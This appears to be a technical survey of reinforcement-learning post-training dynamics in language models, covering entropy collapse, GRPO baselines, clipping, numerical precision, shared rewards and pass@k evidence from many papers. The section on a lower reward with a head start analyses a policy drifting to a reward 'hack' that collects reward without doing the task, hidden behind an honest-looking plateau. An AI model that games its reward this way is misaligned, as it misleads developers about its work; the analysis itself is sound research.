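Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) measured something close to this in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. They tracked traits with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that belongs to the output itself, the change in the trait's average equals the covariance between how strongly each output shows the trait and the factor by which training multiplied that output's probability. A trait can therefore spread without earning any reward, as long as training makes the outputs that show it more likely.

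In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base, a small open model, with GRPO on school mathematics problems and tracked 15 features of its internal activity. Five of these had almost no correlation with reward at the start, and apart from some temporary changes they stayed near their initial levels. This is mild evidence against fast drift in features unrelated to reward. But the run included a small KL penalty and lasted only 20 updates, and drift that grows like a root of time would hardly be visible that soon.

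Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a related framework for identifying which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper includes empirical tests in several reinforcement-learning pipelines.

Checking only the final answer also leaves the wording of a model's reasoning unconstrained. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proves that training on verifiable rewards permits unlimited drift toward strange or seemingly nonsensical language, while supervised fine-tuning doesn't. In experiments, the drift appeared when models had to learn reasoning that the base model couldn't already produce. Koller also proves that limiting the drift limits the expected reward. That result can't come from ties alone, because removing one of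 two tied outputs doesn't reduce the reward.

### When every sample is correct

With a group baseline, a prompt contributes nothing to training when all the samples in its group get the same score, because every advantage is then zero. In groups of eight, this happens 43% of the time when the policy's success rate is 90%, 92% of the time when it is 99%, and 99.2% of the time when it is 99.9%.

A baseline stops the random walk that equal rewards would otherwise cause, preserving any remaining variety. In a language model, the probabilities can still shift because updates on other prompts change the same weights.

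The same property prevents recovery. Suppose A and B are both correct, but B's probability has fallen to 0.1%, and the policy fails 1% of the time. B's logit can change only if a group contains both a sample of B and a failure, which happens in about one in 1,850 groups of eight samples. Even then, the typical group has six samples of A, one of B and one failure, so A's logit rises six times as much as B's. B gains on A only when a group contains more samples of B than of A, which almost never happens at these probabilities. A developer who notices the loss of variety late in training can't expect to reverse it by training longer with the same reward.

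Groups in which every sample fails also produce no update. If a prompt has a success rate of 0.1%, every sample fails in more than 99% of groups of eight. A policy can therefore stay at a low success rate for a long time even if it has not collapsed.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO usually divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is √(p(1 − p)) for pass-or-fail rewards with a success rate of p. In a large group, this division doubles the update at a success rate of 50% and multiplies it by about ten at 99%. Prompts that the policy almost always or almost never solves therefore get more weight relative to the rest.

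On a single prompt with exact averages, dividing by the standard deviation rescales all logit changes by the same factor. The policy therefore passes through the same states as in the table of tied outputs, but faster, and the ratio of A to B eventually grows in proportion to t instead of the square root of t. With groups of eight, the speed-up is limited to a factor of about three late in training, because most groups that still lead to an update then contain exactly one failure and have a standard deviation of 0.33.

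Dividing by the group's standard deviation matters more for near ties, because it removes the scale of the reward. If half of a group earns 0.812 and the other half 0.811, the advantages after division are +1 and −1, the same as for rewards of 1 and 0. In the two-output bandit with a reward gap of 0.001, the better output takes about 6,600 units of time to go from 50% to 90% probability without the division. With the division, it takes 2.7 units for any gap above zero, assuming large groups and no noise in the rewards.

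When a reward model scores two paraphrases almost equally, dividing by the standard deviation can make the policy collapse onto one of them as quickly as if the other were wrong. The division magnifies the small difference even if it is only an error in the reward model. Only an exact tie avoids this effect, because the standard deviation is then zero and implementations such as Soubki and colleagues' simulation set the advantages to zero.

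### A lower reward with a head start

A lower-reward output can remain the most likely for a long time if it starts out ahead, as in the earlier example with three outputs. Geodesic applies this to a task that the policy can either do honestly or "hack" by collecting the reward without doing the task. The honest approach works on 80% of problems, so its average reward is 0.8. The hack always earns 1, and any other output earns 0.

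While the average reward is 0.1, the hack has an advantage of 0.9 and the honest approach 0.7. The honest approach therefore gains on the hack only if it is more than about 1.3 times as likely. Consistent with this, policies in Geodesic's exact-gradient runs converged to the hack when the two started equally likely, while those that started with a small enough probability of hacking learned the honest approach first.

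With more training, the latter group also switched to the hack. The two-output solution gives a rough estimate of how long this takes. Once failures have nearly disappeared, a policy with 99% on the honest approach and 1% on the hack needs about 270 units of time before the two are equally likely. If the hack has only 0.1%, the policy needs about 2,500. A developer who stopped training during this plateau would see an honest model, even though the reward favored the hack all along.

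When Geodesic trained from samples with small groups and a high learning rate, the starting policy no longer determined the outcome. Some starting policies that stayed honest over the same length of training with exact gradients could now sample the hack early and learn it. A low initial probability of hacking therefore gives less protection than the exact-gradient results suggest.

Soubki and colleagues found a comparable split between runs of a real language model. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint suggesting an answer, and only correct answers earned a reward. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 questions per update and eight responses per question. In a later test, two of three runs followed almost every wrong hint when the training hints had been right 75% or 90% of the time, and one of three did when they had been right half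 the time. If the model from that last run followed hints just as closely during training, its average reward was only about 0.5. A model trained without hints answered 99% of the test questions correctly when they had no hint.

### Stalling at a mediocre reward

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse the same kind of delay with exact gradients. Their bandit has one best output, one mediocre output whose reward is above the policy's initial average, and any number of outputs with rewards below that average. If the best output is initially rare enough compared with the mediocre one, the policy first concentrates on the mediocre output and can stay there for an arbitrarily long time.

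An error in the reward can speed up training on the true objective. The proof compares training on the true reward with training on a false one that gives the mediocre output the lowest possible score. With the false reward, the policy moves directly to the best output, which takes at most on the order of 1/x units of time, where x is that output's starting probability. With the true reward, it takes at least on the order of (1/x)^(14/13). If x is one in a million, these bounds are 1 million and 2.9 million, ignoring constants. As x shrinks, the guaranteed ratio between the two times grows slowly, but the difference between them grows without limit.

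In simulations where the best output earned 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, the policy settled on the mediocre output first. It stayed there longer when the best output was rarer at the start. When the mediocre output also earned −1, the policy went straight to the best output. Simulations with sampled gradients showed similar patterns.

Similarity between outputs can change the result. Shang and colleagues also study policies that compute each logit from a list of features, so that training on one output changes the logits of others. If learning the mediocre output lowers the best one's logit, the delay gets longer and the policy may never reach the best output. The mediocre output doesn't necessarily hinder learning when it raises that logit instead. A partly working program often resembles a fully working one, so giving it a middling score may do little harm.

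Shang and colleagues compared partial credit with pass-or-fail scoring by training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts that each contained two extra instructions, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. When the model followed one instruction much more often than the other before training, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the pass-or-fail reward led it to learn both. When it initially followed the two about equally often, both rewards usually worked well.

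They also report opposite cases, in which the policy quickly learned both instructions with partial credit and the pass-or-fail reward failed. Pass-or-fail scoring needs some complete successes, because a group without any gives no update. It removes the intermediate reward at which a policy can stall, but it creates exact ties among correct outputs.

### A reward component that all prompts share

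Everything so far concerns collapse on a single prompt. Some rewards also lead a policy to the same output on many different prompts.

Suppose the reward for output y on prompt x is m(y) + e(x, y), where m(y) is the output's average reward over all prompts and e(x, y) is the part specific to this prompt. If training used only m, the same output would be best for every prompt. The shared part can also decide the outcome when both parts are present, as in this example with two users and three products:

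| Product | Shared part | User 1's total | User 2's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The best policy recommends A to both users. Subtracting the shared part of the reward makes B best for user 1 and C best for user 2. An ordinary baseline can't change which output is best, because it subtracts the same number from every output for a given prompt, so A still has the highest score.

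Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, tested this on language models that recommend products. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on shopping histories from Amazon and then ran 400 steps of GRPO with groups of 16. The reward came from a separate, frozen model that scores how well a product fits a user's history. They counted how many different products the trained model ranked first across all test users, of whom there were 15,750 for beauty products and 19,679 for sports goods. With product codes based on the items' descriptions, the averages over three runs were:

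| Reward used in training | Beauty | Sports |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 1,317 | 840 |
| Random numbers | 1,313 | 840 |
| Full score | 837 | 169 |
| Product's average score only | 32 | 15 |
| Score minus the product's average | 1,830 | 699 |
| The same, divided by the product's spread of scores | 1,915 | 1,652 |

Across both datasets and two kinds of product code, the last correction gave 1.6 to 9.8 times as many different top products as the full score, with the largest increase on the sports data. Accuracy changed little. The share of users whose actual next product was among the model's top ten fell from 8.4% to 8.2% for beauty products and rose from 4.2% to 4.6% for sports goods.

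Random rewards left the number of products almost unchanged, so sampling noise alone doesn't explain the concentration at this length of training. Maximising the full score wouldn't cause it either. When the scoring model ranked the whole beauty catalog directly, it put 3,407 different products first, so a policy that maximised the score would have been more varied than the one before training. A likely reason training reduced variety instead is that all users share the network's weights. Updates from the shared part of the score push those weights in the same direction for everyone, while updates from the personal parts partly cancel. Li and colleagues identify the shared part as a contributor, but their experiments don't measure how much of the concentration it causes.

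Training on the average score alone left 32 and 15 products at the top, although the best policy for that reward recommends a single product to everyone. The runs had probably not converged. With a second kind of product code, which gives each product its own token, raising the learning rate from 0.0000003 to 0.00001 reduced the number of top products after 400 steps from 705 to 194 for beauty and from 326 to 50 for sports.

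## From one choice to a whole text: what makes token entropy fall or rise

A bandit makes one choice, while a language model makes a new choice at every token. We can treat each prefix, meaning the prompt plus the tokens written so far, as a small bandit of its own. Its arms are the possible next tokens, and a token's reward is the average reward of the responses that the policy goes on to write after it. With exact gradients, the logit of token a after prefix s then changes at the rate

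d(s) π(a | s) A(s, a),

where A(s, a) is the token's advantage and d(s) is the probability that the policy writes that prefix at all. Apart from d(s), this is the bandit's update rule.

If every prefix had its own logits, training would barely change long responses, because a policy rarely writes the same 100-token prefix twice. Language models can learn from so few visits because all prefixes share the network's weights. The formulas below are therefore accurate for small steps when each prefix has its own logits, but only a guide for a network.

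### Token entropy and response entropy

Researchers usually track the average entropy of the next-token distribution. The entropy of the whole response is the sum of the token entropies along it, averaged over the policy's responses. A policy with an average token entropy of 0.02 would look fully collapsed on a training chart, even though it has not collapsed onto a single output. If its responses are 200 tokens long, their entropy is 4, equivalent to about 55 equally likely responses. At 2,000 tokens, the entropy is 40, equivalent to more than 10¹⁷ equally likely responses, though many of these may differ only in wording.

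Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, also split response entropy by outcome. For a pass-or-fail reward with success rate p,

response entropy = entropy of pass or fail + p × (entropy among correct responses) + (1 − p) × (entropy among wrong ones).

Suppose a policy succeeds half the time, with two equally likely correct responses and 1,000 equally likely wrong ones. Its entropy is 4.49. If it stops making mistakes and still gives both correct responses equally often, its entropy drops to 0.69, though its correct responses are as varied as before. Yu and colleagues found that wrong responses also had higher entropy in real models. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six training methods, and average token entropy was higher in wrong responses than in correct ones in all 12 cases. When they compared responses to the same questions, the difference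 was statistically clear in 10 of the 12.

### The covariance formula

Suppose an update changes each token's logit by a small amount δ(a), and let m be the average of these changes, weighted by the policy's probabilities. The softmax function then changes each probability by π(a)(δ(a) − m). Differentiating H = −Σ π log π gives one term with log π and another that is just the sum of the probability changes. That sum is zero, so

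change in H ≈ −Σ π(a) (δ(a) − m) log π(a) = −Cov( log π, δ ).

The covariance is positive when likelier tokens tend to gain more in their logits, and entropy then falls. Under policy-gradient training on separate logits, δ(a) is ηπ(a)A(a), which gives

change in H ≈ −η Cov( log π(a), π(a)A(a) ).

With the natural gradient, the advantage is no longer multiplied by π(a). Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced this account for reasoning models in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, adapting a derivation they credit to Liu.

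Take two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20%, where the likely one earns 0.1 more. Their advantages are 0.02 and −0.08. Multiplying each by its token's probability gives logit changes of +0.016 and −0.016 per unit of step size. With two tokens, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the gap in log-probability times the gap in logit changes:

0.16 × 1.386 × 0.032 = 0.0071.

Entropy starts at 0.500 and falls by about 0.0071 per unit of step size. If the rare token instead gets 0.1 more reward, the logit changes swap signs and entropy rises at the same rate.

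Entropy can rise and then fall within a single run. If the better token starts at a probability of 1%, entropy rises from 0.056 to 0.693 by the time the token reaches 50%, then falls. Expected reward increases throughout, so a policy can gain entropy while it learns to do something it seldom did before.

### What a single sampled token does

The covariance is an average over all tokens, but an actual update comes from the tokens the policy sampled. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) works out how updating one token affects entropy. If training raises only that token's logit, entropy H falls when the token's probability is above e^(−H) and rises when it is below. Since e^H is the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy, the threshold is one divided by that number. In the 80/20 example, the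 threshold is 61%.

A policy-gradient update also changes the other logits, which moves the threshold up. For a sampled token k with advantage A, the change in entropy is approximately

−ηA ( S(k) − S̄ ), where S(a) = π(a)( log π(a) + H )

and S̄ is the policy's average of S. As *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) also emphasises, this is the advantage times a quantity that depends only on the token and its context. For the 80/20 policy, the changes per unit of step size are:

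| Sampled token | Advantage +1 | Advantage −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Likely (80%) | −0.089 | +0.089 |
| Rare (20%) | +0.355 | −0.355 |

Rewarding likely tokens and punishing rare ones lowers entropy, while rewarding rare tokens and punishing likely ones raises it. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested these four cases on 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*. They loosened the limits on updates for one case at a time, counting tokens with a probability above 70% as likely and those below 30% as rare. Entropy moved in the predicted direction in all four cases.

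### How well the formula fits language models

Cui and colleagues checked the formula on Qwen2.5-7B, using GRPO with new samples for every update. They treated each response as one action and divided its log-probability by its length. The covariance was large early in training, when entropy fell fastest, and then settled at a lower level. It stayed positive, so entropy kept falling. It was also higher on easy prompts, where the model's high-probability responses are usually correct. The experiment shows two curves with similar shapes, which is weaker evidence than the exact match described in the paper's abstract.

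A few tokens have a very large effect on entropy. Cui and colleagues calculated how much each sampled token contributed to the natural-gradient version of the covariance at the first training step. The average contribution was 0.003, but the top 0.2% of tokens averaged 3.112. Those tokens add about 0.006 to the overall average, which would be negative without them. The top half of tokens averaged 0.152, so the bottom half averaged about −0.146. The steady fall in entropy is therefore a small difference between large opposing effects, and minor changes to the training method can reverse it.

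Yu and colleagues later found a closer match. The covariance predicted the direction of entropy change in 42 of 44 intervals between saved checkpoints and explained 94% of the variation in the size of that change. They ran each experiment with only one random seed.

The account has two parts, however. The first, the relation between entropy and logit changes, follows from calculus and holds for any sufficiently small change, whatever its cause. Yu and colleagues mainly test this part, since they compare the model's predictions at successive checkpoints. The second is the claim that each logit changes in proportion to π times the advantage. This assumes that each logit is a separate parameter and is updated by plain gradient steps, and neither is true in language-model training.

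### Correct and wrong responses

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. Most sampled tokens are likely ones, so rewarding a correct response mostly lowers entropy and punishing a wrong one mostly raises it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, prove a version of this without assuming separate logits. They show that entropy falls when the advantage is positive and rises when it is negative, provided the sampled response is likely enough.

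GRPO loses entropy even though its advantages average zero. In training runs on Qwen3-4B-Base, Li and colleagues found that correct responses were consistently more likely than wrong ones, so the sharpening from correct responses outweighed the flattening from wrong ones. They also found that training only on correct responses mostly lowers entropy, while training only on wrong ones mostly raises it. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of entropy loss.

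The average gradient is the same for both kinds of training, however. Suppose the 80% token is correct and the 20% token is wrong. Rewards of 1 for the correct token and 0 for the wrong one lower entropy by an average of 0.8 × 0.089 = 0.071 per unit of step size. Rewards of 0 and −1 lower it by 0.2 × 0.355, which is also 0.071. The two schemes differ only by a constant added to every reward, which never affects the average gradient, even in a network with shared weights.

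With the average reward as baseline, wrong samples cause four-fifths of the entropy loss in this example, because they lower the probability of a token that is already rare. If learning from correct and wrong responses moves a real model's entropy in opposite directions, the difference must come from something the average gradient leaves out. Candidates include sampling noise, the optimizer, and the reuse and clipping of samples.

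### Reused samples and clipping

Generating responses takes a lot of compute, so PPO and GRPO often make several updates from one batch. After the first update, the policy differs from the one that wrote the samples. Clipping limits the effect of this mismatch. With the usual setting of 0.2, the loss stops pushing a sampled token's probability up once it has grown by 20%, and stops pushing it down once it has fallen by 20%.

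These limits mostly affect rare tokens. The upper limit stops a 1% token at 1.2%, but it never affects a 90% token, which can't grow by 20%. A 1% token reaches the lower limit, a loss of a fifth of its probability, after a logit drop of only about 0.22, while a 90% token takes a drop of about 1.25. The upper limit therefore blocks increases in rare tokens' probabilities that would have raised entropy, and the lower limit blocks decreases that would have lowered it.

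Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, isolated this effect with random rewards. Without clipping, such rewards don't change entropy on average, at least for small steps. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), a paper on spurious rewards, similarly notes that Cui and colleagues' formula implies constant entropy, and turns to clipping for a fuller explanation. Park and colleagues prove, under certain conditions, that the upper clipping limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it. Their result depends on pretrained models putting most of the probability on a few tokens at each position. In their experiments with several model families, training on random rewards reduced entropy.

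Jin and colleagues varied the limits while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems:

| Limit on increases | Limit on decreases | Entropy during training |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | Falls to a low level |
| 28% | 20% | Rises |
| 20% | 28% | Falls furthest |
| 20% | 12% | Falls, but less than with 20% and 20% |
| None | None | Falls, but stays higher than in every other setting except 28% and 20% |

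Increasing the number of updates per batch from one to two or four made entropy fall faster when both limits were 20%, and rise faster when the upper limit was 28%. Reusing samples therefore amplifies whichever trend the other settings produce.

*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. GRPO, which went through each batch twice, lost nearly 90% of its entropy. RLOO, with a single update per batch, lost considerably less. A variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation behaved much like GRPO, so the division doesn't explain why GRPO lost more entropy than RLOO.

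Petrenko and colleagues also show that, with clipping set at 0.2, one batch can lower entropy by at most 20%. This offers little protection over a whole run, since ten such losses would leave 11% of the original entropy. The derivation also assumes that clipping keeps every token's probability within its limits. In practice, clipping only stops further updates from a sampled token that has already crossed its limit, and updates from other tokens can still push its probability further.

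### Numerical precision

Much training software stores numbers in BF16, a 16-bit format with a wide range but few significant digits. Petrenko and colleagues found that common software rounds log-probabilities to BF16 before calculating the ratios used for clipping. For a token with a log-probability between −4 and −8 (a probability of roughly 2% to 0.03%), BF16 can represent only multiples of 1/32, so the calculated ratio can be off by about 3%.

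They prove that these errors make the ratio too high on average. Rewarded tokens then reach the upper limit too early and punished tokens reach the lower limit too late, and both effects reduce entropy. In their measurements, rounding made the policy hit the upper limit more often and the lower limit less often. But the average bias seems too small to explain much. If the two rounding errors are independent, the bias is less than 0.01% for these tokens, compared with a clipping limit of 20%.

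Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model completes tasks by operating simulated apps. They used DAPO, a relative of GRPO, with clipping limits of 28% and 20%. With the standard software, entropy collapsed. When they removed the rounding and switched to FP16, a 16-bit format with more significant digits, entropy rose rapidly under the same algorithm. Because they made both changes together, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of removing the rounding from that of using FP16. Even so, some published cases of entropy collapse may have come from the software rather than the algorithm, as they suggest.

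### Shared parameters

The formulas with π times the advantage assume that training on one token doesn't directly alter the scores of others. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) states this assumption explicitly. Petrenko and colleagues give a version without it:

change in H ≈ −η E[ A(a) ( log π(a′) + H ) u(a)·u(a′) ].

Here a and a′ are tokens drawn independently from the policy at the same prefix, and u(a) is the gradient of log π(a) with respect to the network's weights. The dot product u(a)·u(a′) measures how much rewarding a also raises the log-probability of a′. If a wrong token and a likely correct one have similar gradients, punishing the wrong token also lowers the probability of the correct one, and entropy can rise.

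This also happens between whole responses. In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) trained language-model agents to complete household tasks in a text-based world (AlfWorld) or shop on a simulated website (WebShop). Entropy first fell as the models learned the required action format. It then rose sharply, fell again, and repeated the cycle.

They trace the rises to the heavy overlap between the network's internal representations of correct and wrong attempts. Just before one rise, the gradients of the wrong attempts were strongly aligned with those of the correct ones, so punishing the wrong attempts also made the correct ones less likely. Because the correct attempts were the most likely ones, the covariance became negative and entropy rose. The policy then produced more varied attempts with less similar representations, which let the probability of correct attempts recover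 until the attempts became alike again.

During the rises, the models more often repeated sentences and chose product attributes that weren't on the webpage. An extra training term that pushes apart the representations of correct and wrong attempts made training more stable, which supports the explanation. With one Llama model, the term raised the success rate from 0% to about 80%.

### Training failures with rising entropy

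Li and colleagues say that entropy usually falls and stays low in models trained on single-turn reasoning, unlike in their agents. But entropy can also rise when training on mathematics problems fails. In *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied four combinations of model and dataset, three of them with mathematics problems, using Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. They counted a run as failed if the reward fell by more than half within 50 steps and stayed low for at least 10. All four runs failed after between 160 and 600 steps, and entropy rose sharply each time.

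YSS and colleagues then used the sampled-token formula to decide which updates to keep. Dropping tokens with a large predicted increase in entropy kept training stable in all four cases. Also dropping tokens with a large predicted decrease made every run fail earlier than with no filter. On one set of mathematics problems, Gemma3-4B failed after about 250 steps instead of roughly 500. The second filter removed more of the training signal than the first but hurt training, so smaller updates alone can't explain why the first helped.

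This is good evidence that rising entropy helped cause the failures. But we can't infer much from it about how common such failures are, because YSS and colleagues deliberately chose settings in which training broke down. All of their runs also made four updates per batch, which amplifies entropy changes in either direction.

One of Yu and colleagues' runs broke down even though its method, Clip-Cov, was designed to slow the loss of entropy. Between steps 3,600 and 4,000, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a set of math problems fell from 60.8% to 0.2%. Its responses ran to the length limit, and the share containing a final answer in the required format dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Almost every response in a group now failed, so the rewards no longer differed and most updates gave the model no signal to recover from.

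## What has been measured in language models

The theory describes where a policy ends up if training goes on long enough, but in practice fine-tuning stops after hundreds or thousands of updates. Researchers also usually measure something easier than collapse itself, such as average token entropy or how many problems a model still solves when given many attempts.

### Early evidence: wedding parties and translation

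The best-known story of collapse in a language model comes from Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI. Researchers there had over-optimized a GPT model against a reward model that scored how positive a text sounded. Whatever the prompt, the model's text ended up describing a wedding party. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model broke off its story and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

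Christiano told this story to another researcher, who published it in 2022 without training logs or a KL coefficient. The prompts all came from a fiction dataset. As told, the model converged on weddings as a topic rather than on a single text, since it led up to the wedding differently for each prompt. The likely cause is a reward component that all prompts share. A crude sentiment scorer may assign a higher probability of positive sentiment to weddings than to other happy events, whatever the opening.

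Machine translation provides better-documented early evidence. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German–English system with plain REINFORCE and no KL penalty. The reward was based on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. Average token entropy fell moderately, from 3.45 to 2.82, leaving the policy far from collapse. The drop is equivalent to going from about 32 equally likely next tokens to about 17.

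In a simulation from the same paper, the policy became nearly deterministic. It was a softmax policy over 30,715 tokens, with starting logits from the translation model. The reward was 2 for one target token, 1 for the ten tokens that were most likely at the start, and 0 for the rest. Within 100,000 steps, entropy fell from 3 to about 0.001. In the cases plotted, the target became the most likely token within that time only if it started as the second most likely. When it started third or fourth, the policy became nearly deterministic on a worse token, as the bandit theory predicts for a good output with a low starting probability. The translation system had much less opportunity to converge this way, because the same sentence and prefix rarely came up more than a few times.

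Choshen and colleagues repeated the translation experiment with a reward of 1 for every output. BLEU rose from 30.31 to 30.72, compared with 30.73 under the real reward. They suspected that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning in translation came from sharpening the distribution, regardless of the reward.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, tested this on a harder problem. They took a system trained on one kind of text and adapted it to another, again without a KL penalty:

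| Training on the new kind of text | BLEU | Rise in the likeliest token's average probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.74 | – |
| REINFORCE, real reward | 22.34 | 89% |
| REINFORCE, real reward minus its running average | 24.31 | 95% |
| REINFORCE, constant reward | 19.74 | 115% |
| Imitating its own translations | 19.74 | 99% |
| Imitating human translations | 28.25 | 25% |

The constant reward sharpened the policy the most but did not improve its BLEU score, which exactly matches the starting model's, presumably because no later checkpoint was better. Sharpening can therefore happen without an informative reward, but it helps only if the outputs the model already makes most probable are good.

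The two papers' results still differ for text similar to the system's original training data, where Kiegeland and Kreutzer found that a constant reward raised BLEU by only 0.04 and the most likely token's probability by 1%. Different step sizes could explain the difference, since the effect of sampling noise grows with the square of the step size.

### Random rewards in reasoning models

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported a similar result in mathematical reasoning in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each response a random reward. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers.

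Before training, the model wrote Python code to work through problems in about 65% of its responses, although it couldn't run the code. After training, it did so in more than 90%, even when the rewards carried no useful information. Its responses with code were also more often correct than those without. Llama and OLMo models, which lack this useful tendency, gained little or nothing from the same training.

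Shao and colleagues traced the shift to clipping. When they turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain. Park and colleagues later traced the loss of entropy under random rewards to clipping as well.

This is a shift toward one style of solution, with plenty of variation left within it. When a model's most common approach is also its best, almost any sharpening raises accuracy and so looks like learning. Showing that a reward taught the model something therefore requires a control with an uninformative reward and a second family of models.

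### Entropy and accuracy in logged runs

Cui and colleagues, whose covariance formula links entropy loss to likely tokens with high advantages, also measured how entropy and accuracy move together. They trained 11 open models from four families without a KL penalty. Accuracy R on held-out problems closely followed

R = −a exp(H) + b,

where H is the average token entropy and a and b are constants fitted to each model and dataset. At zero entropy, accuracy would level off at b − a. Under this formula, a fall in entropy from 0.6 to 0.1 delivers 87% of the gain available between 0.6 and zero. Most of the change came early. The first 200 of 2,400 updates accounted for 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain.

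Cui and colleagues describe this as trading entropy for performance, but a close fit doesn't show that losing entropy causes the gain. In the two-output bandit, the probability of the better output determines both the expected reward and the entropy, so plotting one against the other always gives a perfect curve. The formula was also fitted to runs in which nobody intervened to control entropy. Jin and colleagues found that changing the clipping limits can make entropy rise during training, and the formula may not hold in that case.

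Verma's (2026) book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, which covers runs on one or a few GPUs, reports two much smaller experiments. In one, Qwen3-4B learned to answer questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns, without any entropy control. Token entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps. Verma says the sampled attempts became alike, their rewards stopped differing, and learning stalled.

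The book calls this entropy collapse, but the entropy of whole responses was probably still substantial. For a response of 200 tokens, an average token entropy of 0.070 adds up to 14, equivalent to about 1.2 million equally likely responses. At 0.188, the number would have been about 2 × 10¹⁶. The attempts may well have become alike in their search queries and answers, which affect the reward more than the wording does.

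Verma logged the endpoints of the published curve and interpolated between them, so the curve is less informative than it looks. Early accuracy figures for the search agents are also unreliable, because many came from about 36 questions per dataset, which gives a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

The second run came much closer to a single output. It trained Qwen3-14B to repair software bugs, with no KL penalty and a reward only when the tests passed. In about 30 steps, token entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 and responses shrank to about four tokens. Four tokens at 0.03 each give a total entropy of 0.12, about the same as that of a policy that writes one output 97% of the time.

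The policy collapsed onto a four-token output, which is too short to repair a software project and so couldn't have earned a high reward. A bandit model with exact gradients can't explain this collapse, because expected reward never falls in that model. Verma attributes the collapse to rare successes combined with training all of the model's weights. With so few successes, noise from a handful of updates could have moved the shared weights a long way, but one run isn't enough to identify the cause.

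### Does the model still find other solutions?

pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct, comes closer to measuring what a user loses. A policy that always writes the same response has the same pass@k at every k, since further samples repeat the first. A curve that rises with k therefore rules out full collapse on at least some of the problems.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one sample per problem, but the base models usually overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points with 128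 samples per problem. Yue and colleagues also trained models with six reinforcement learning algorithms, without a KL penalty, and found only small differences between the algorithms.

The curves of the trained models still rose with k, so these models had not collapsed to one response. They solved fewer different problems given many attempts. A policy can lose this coverage while keeping a great deal of entropy, as an invented example with two problems shows:

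| | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem 1 | 60% | 95% |
| Chance of solving problem 2 | 1% | 0.1% |
| Average pass@1 | 30.5% | 47.6% |
| Average pass@256 | 96.2% | 61.3% |

On problem 2, the chance of success fell by less than one percentage point. This drop hardly affects the average score for a single attempt, but with 256 attempts, the model goes from usually solving the problem to usually failing.

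One reply to Yue and colleagues is that lucky guesses may inflate base models' scores at large k. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses at a problem have a 23% chance of including the right answer. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted a response as correct only if its answer was right and another language model judged its reasoning correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME problems even with many samples. Some of the base models' advantage at large k therefore probably comes from guessing. Guessing is a much weaker explanation for programming tasks, because a wrong program seldom passes every test.

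Another reply is that the training was too short and too narrow. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. They used a KL penalty and periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. On some tasks, mostly those where the base model had been weak, pass@k improved at every k they measured, so loss of coverage, though common, is not inevitable. On other tasks, pass@k fell at large k.

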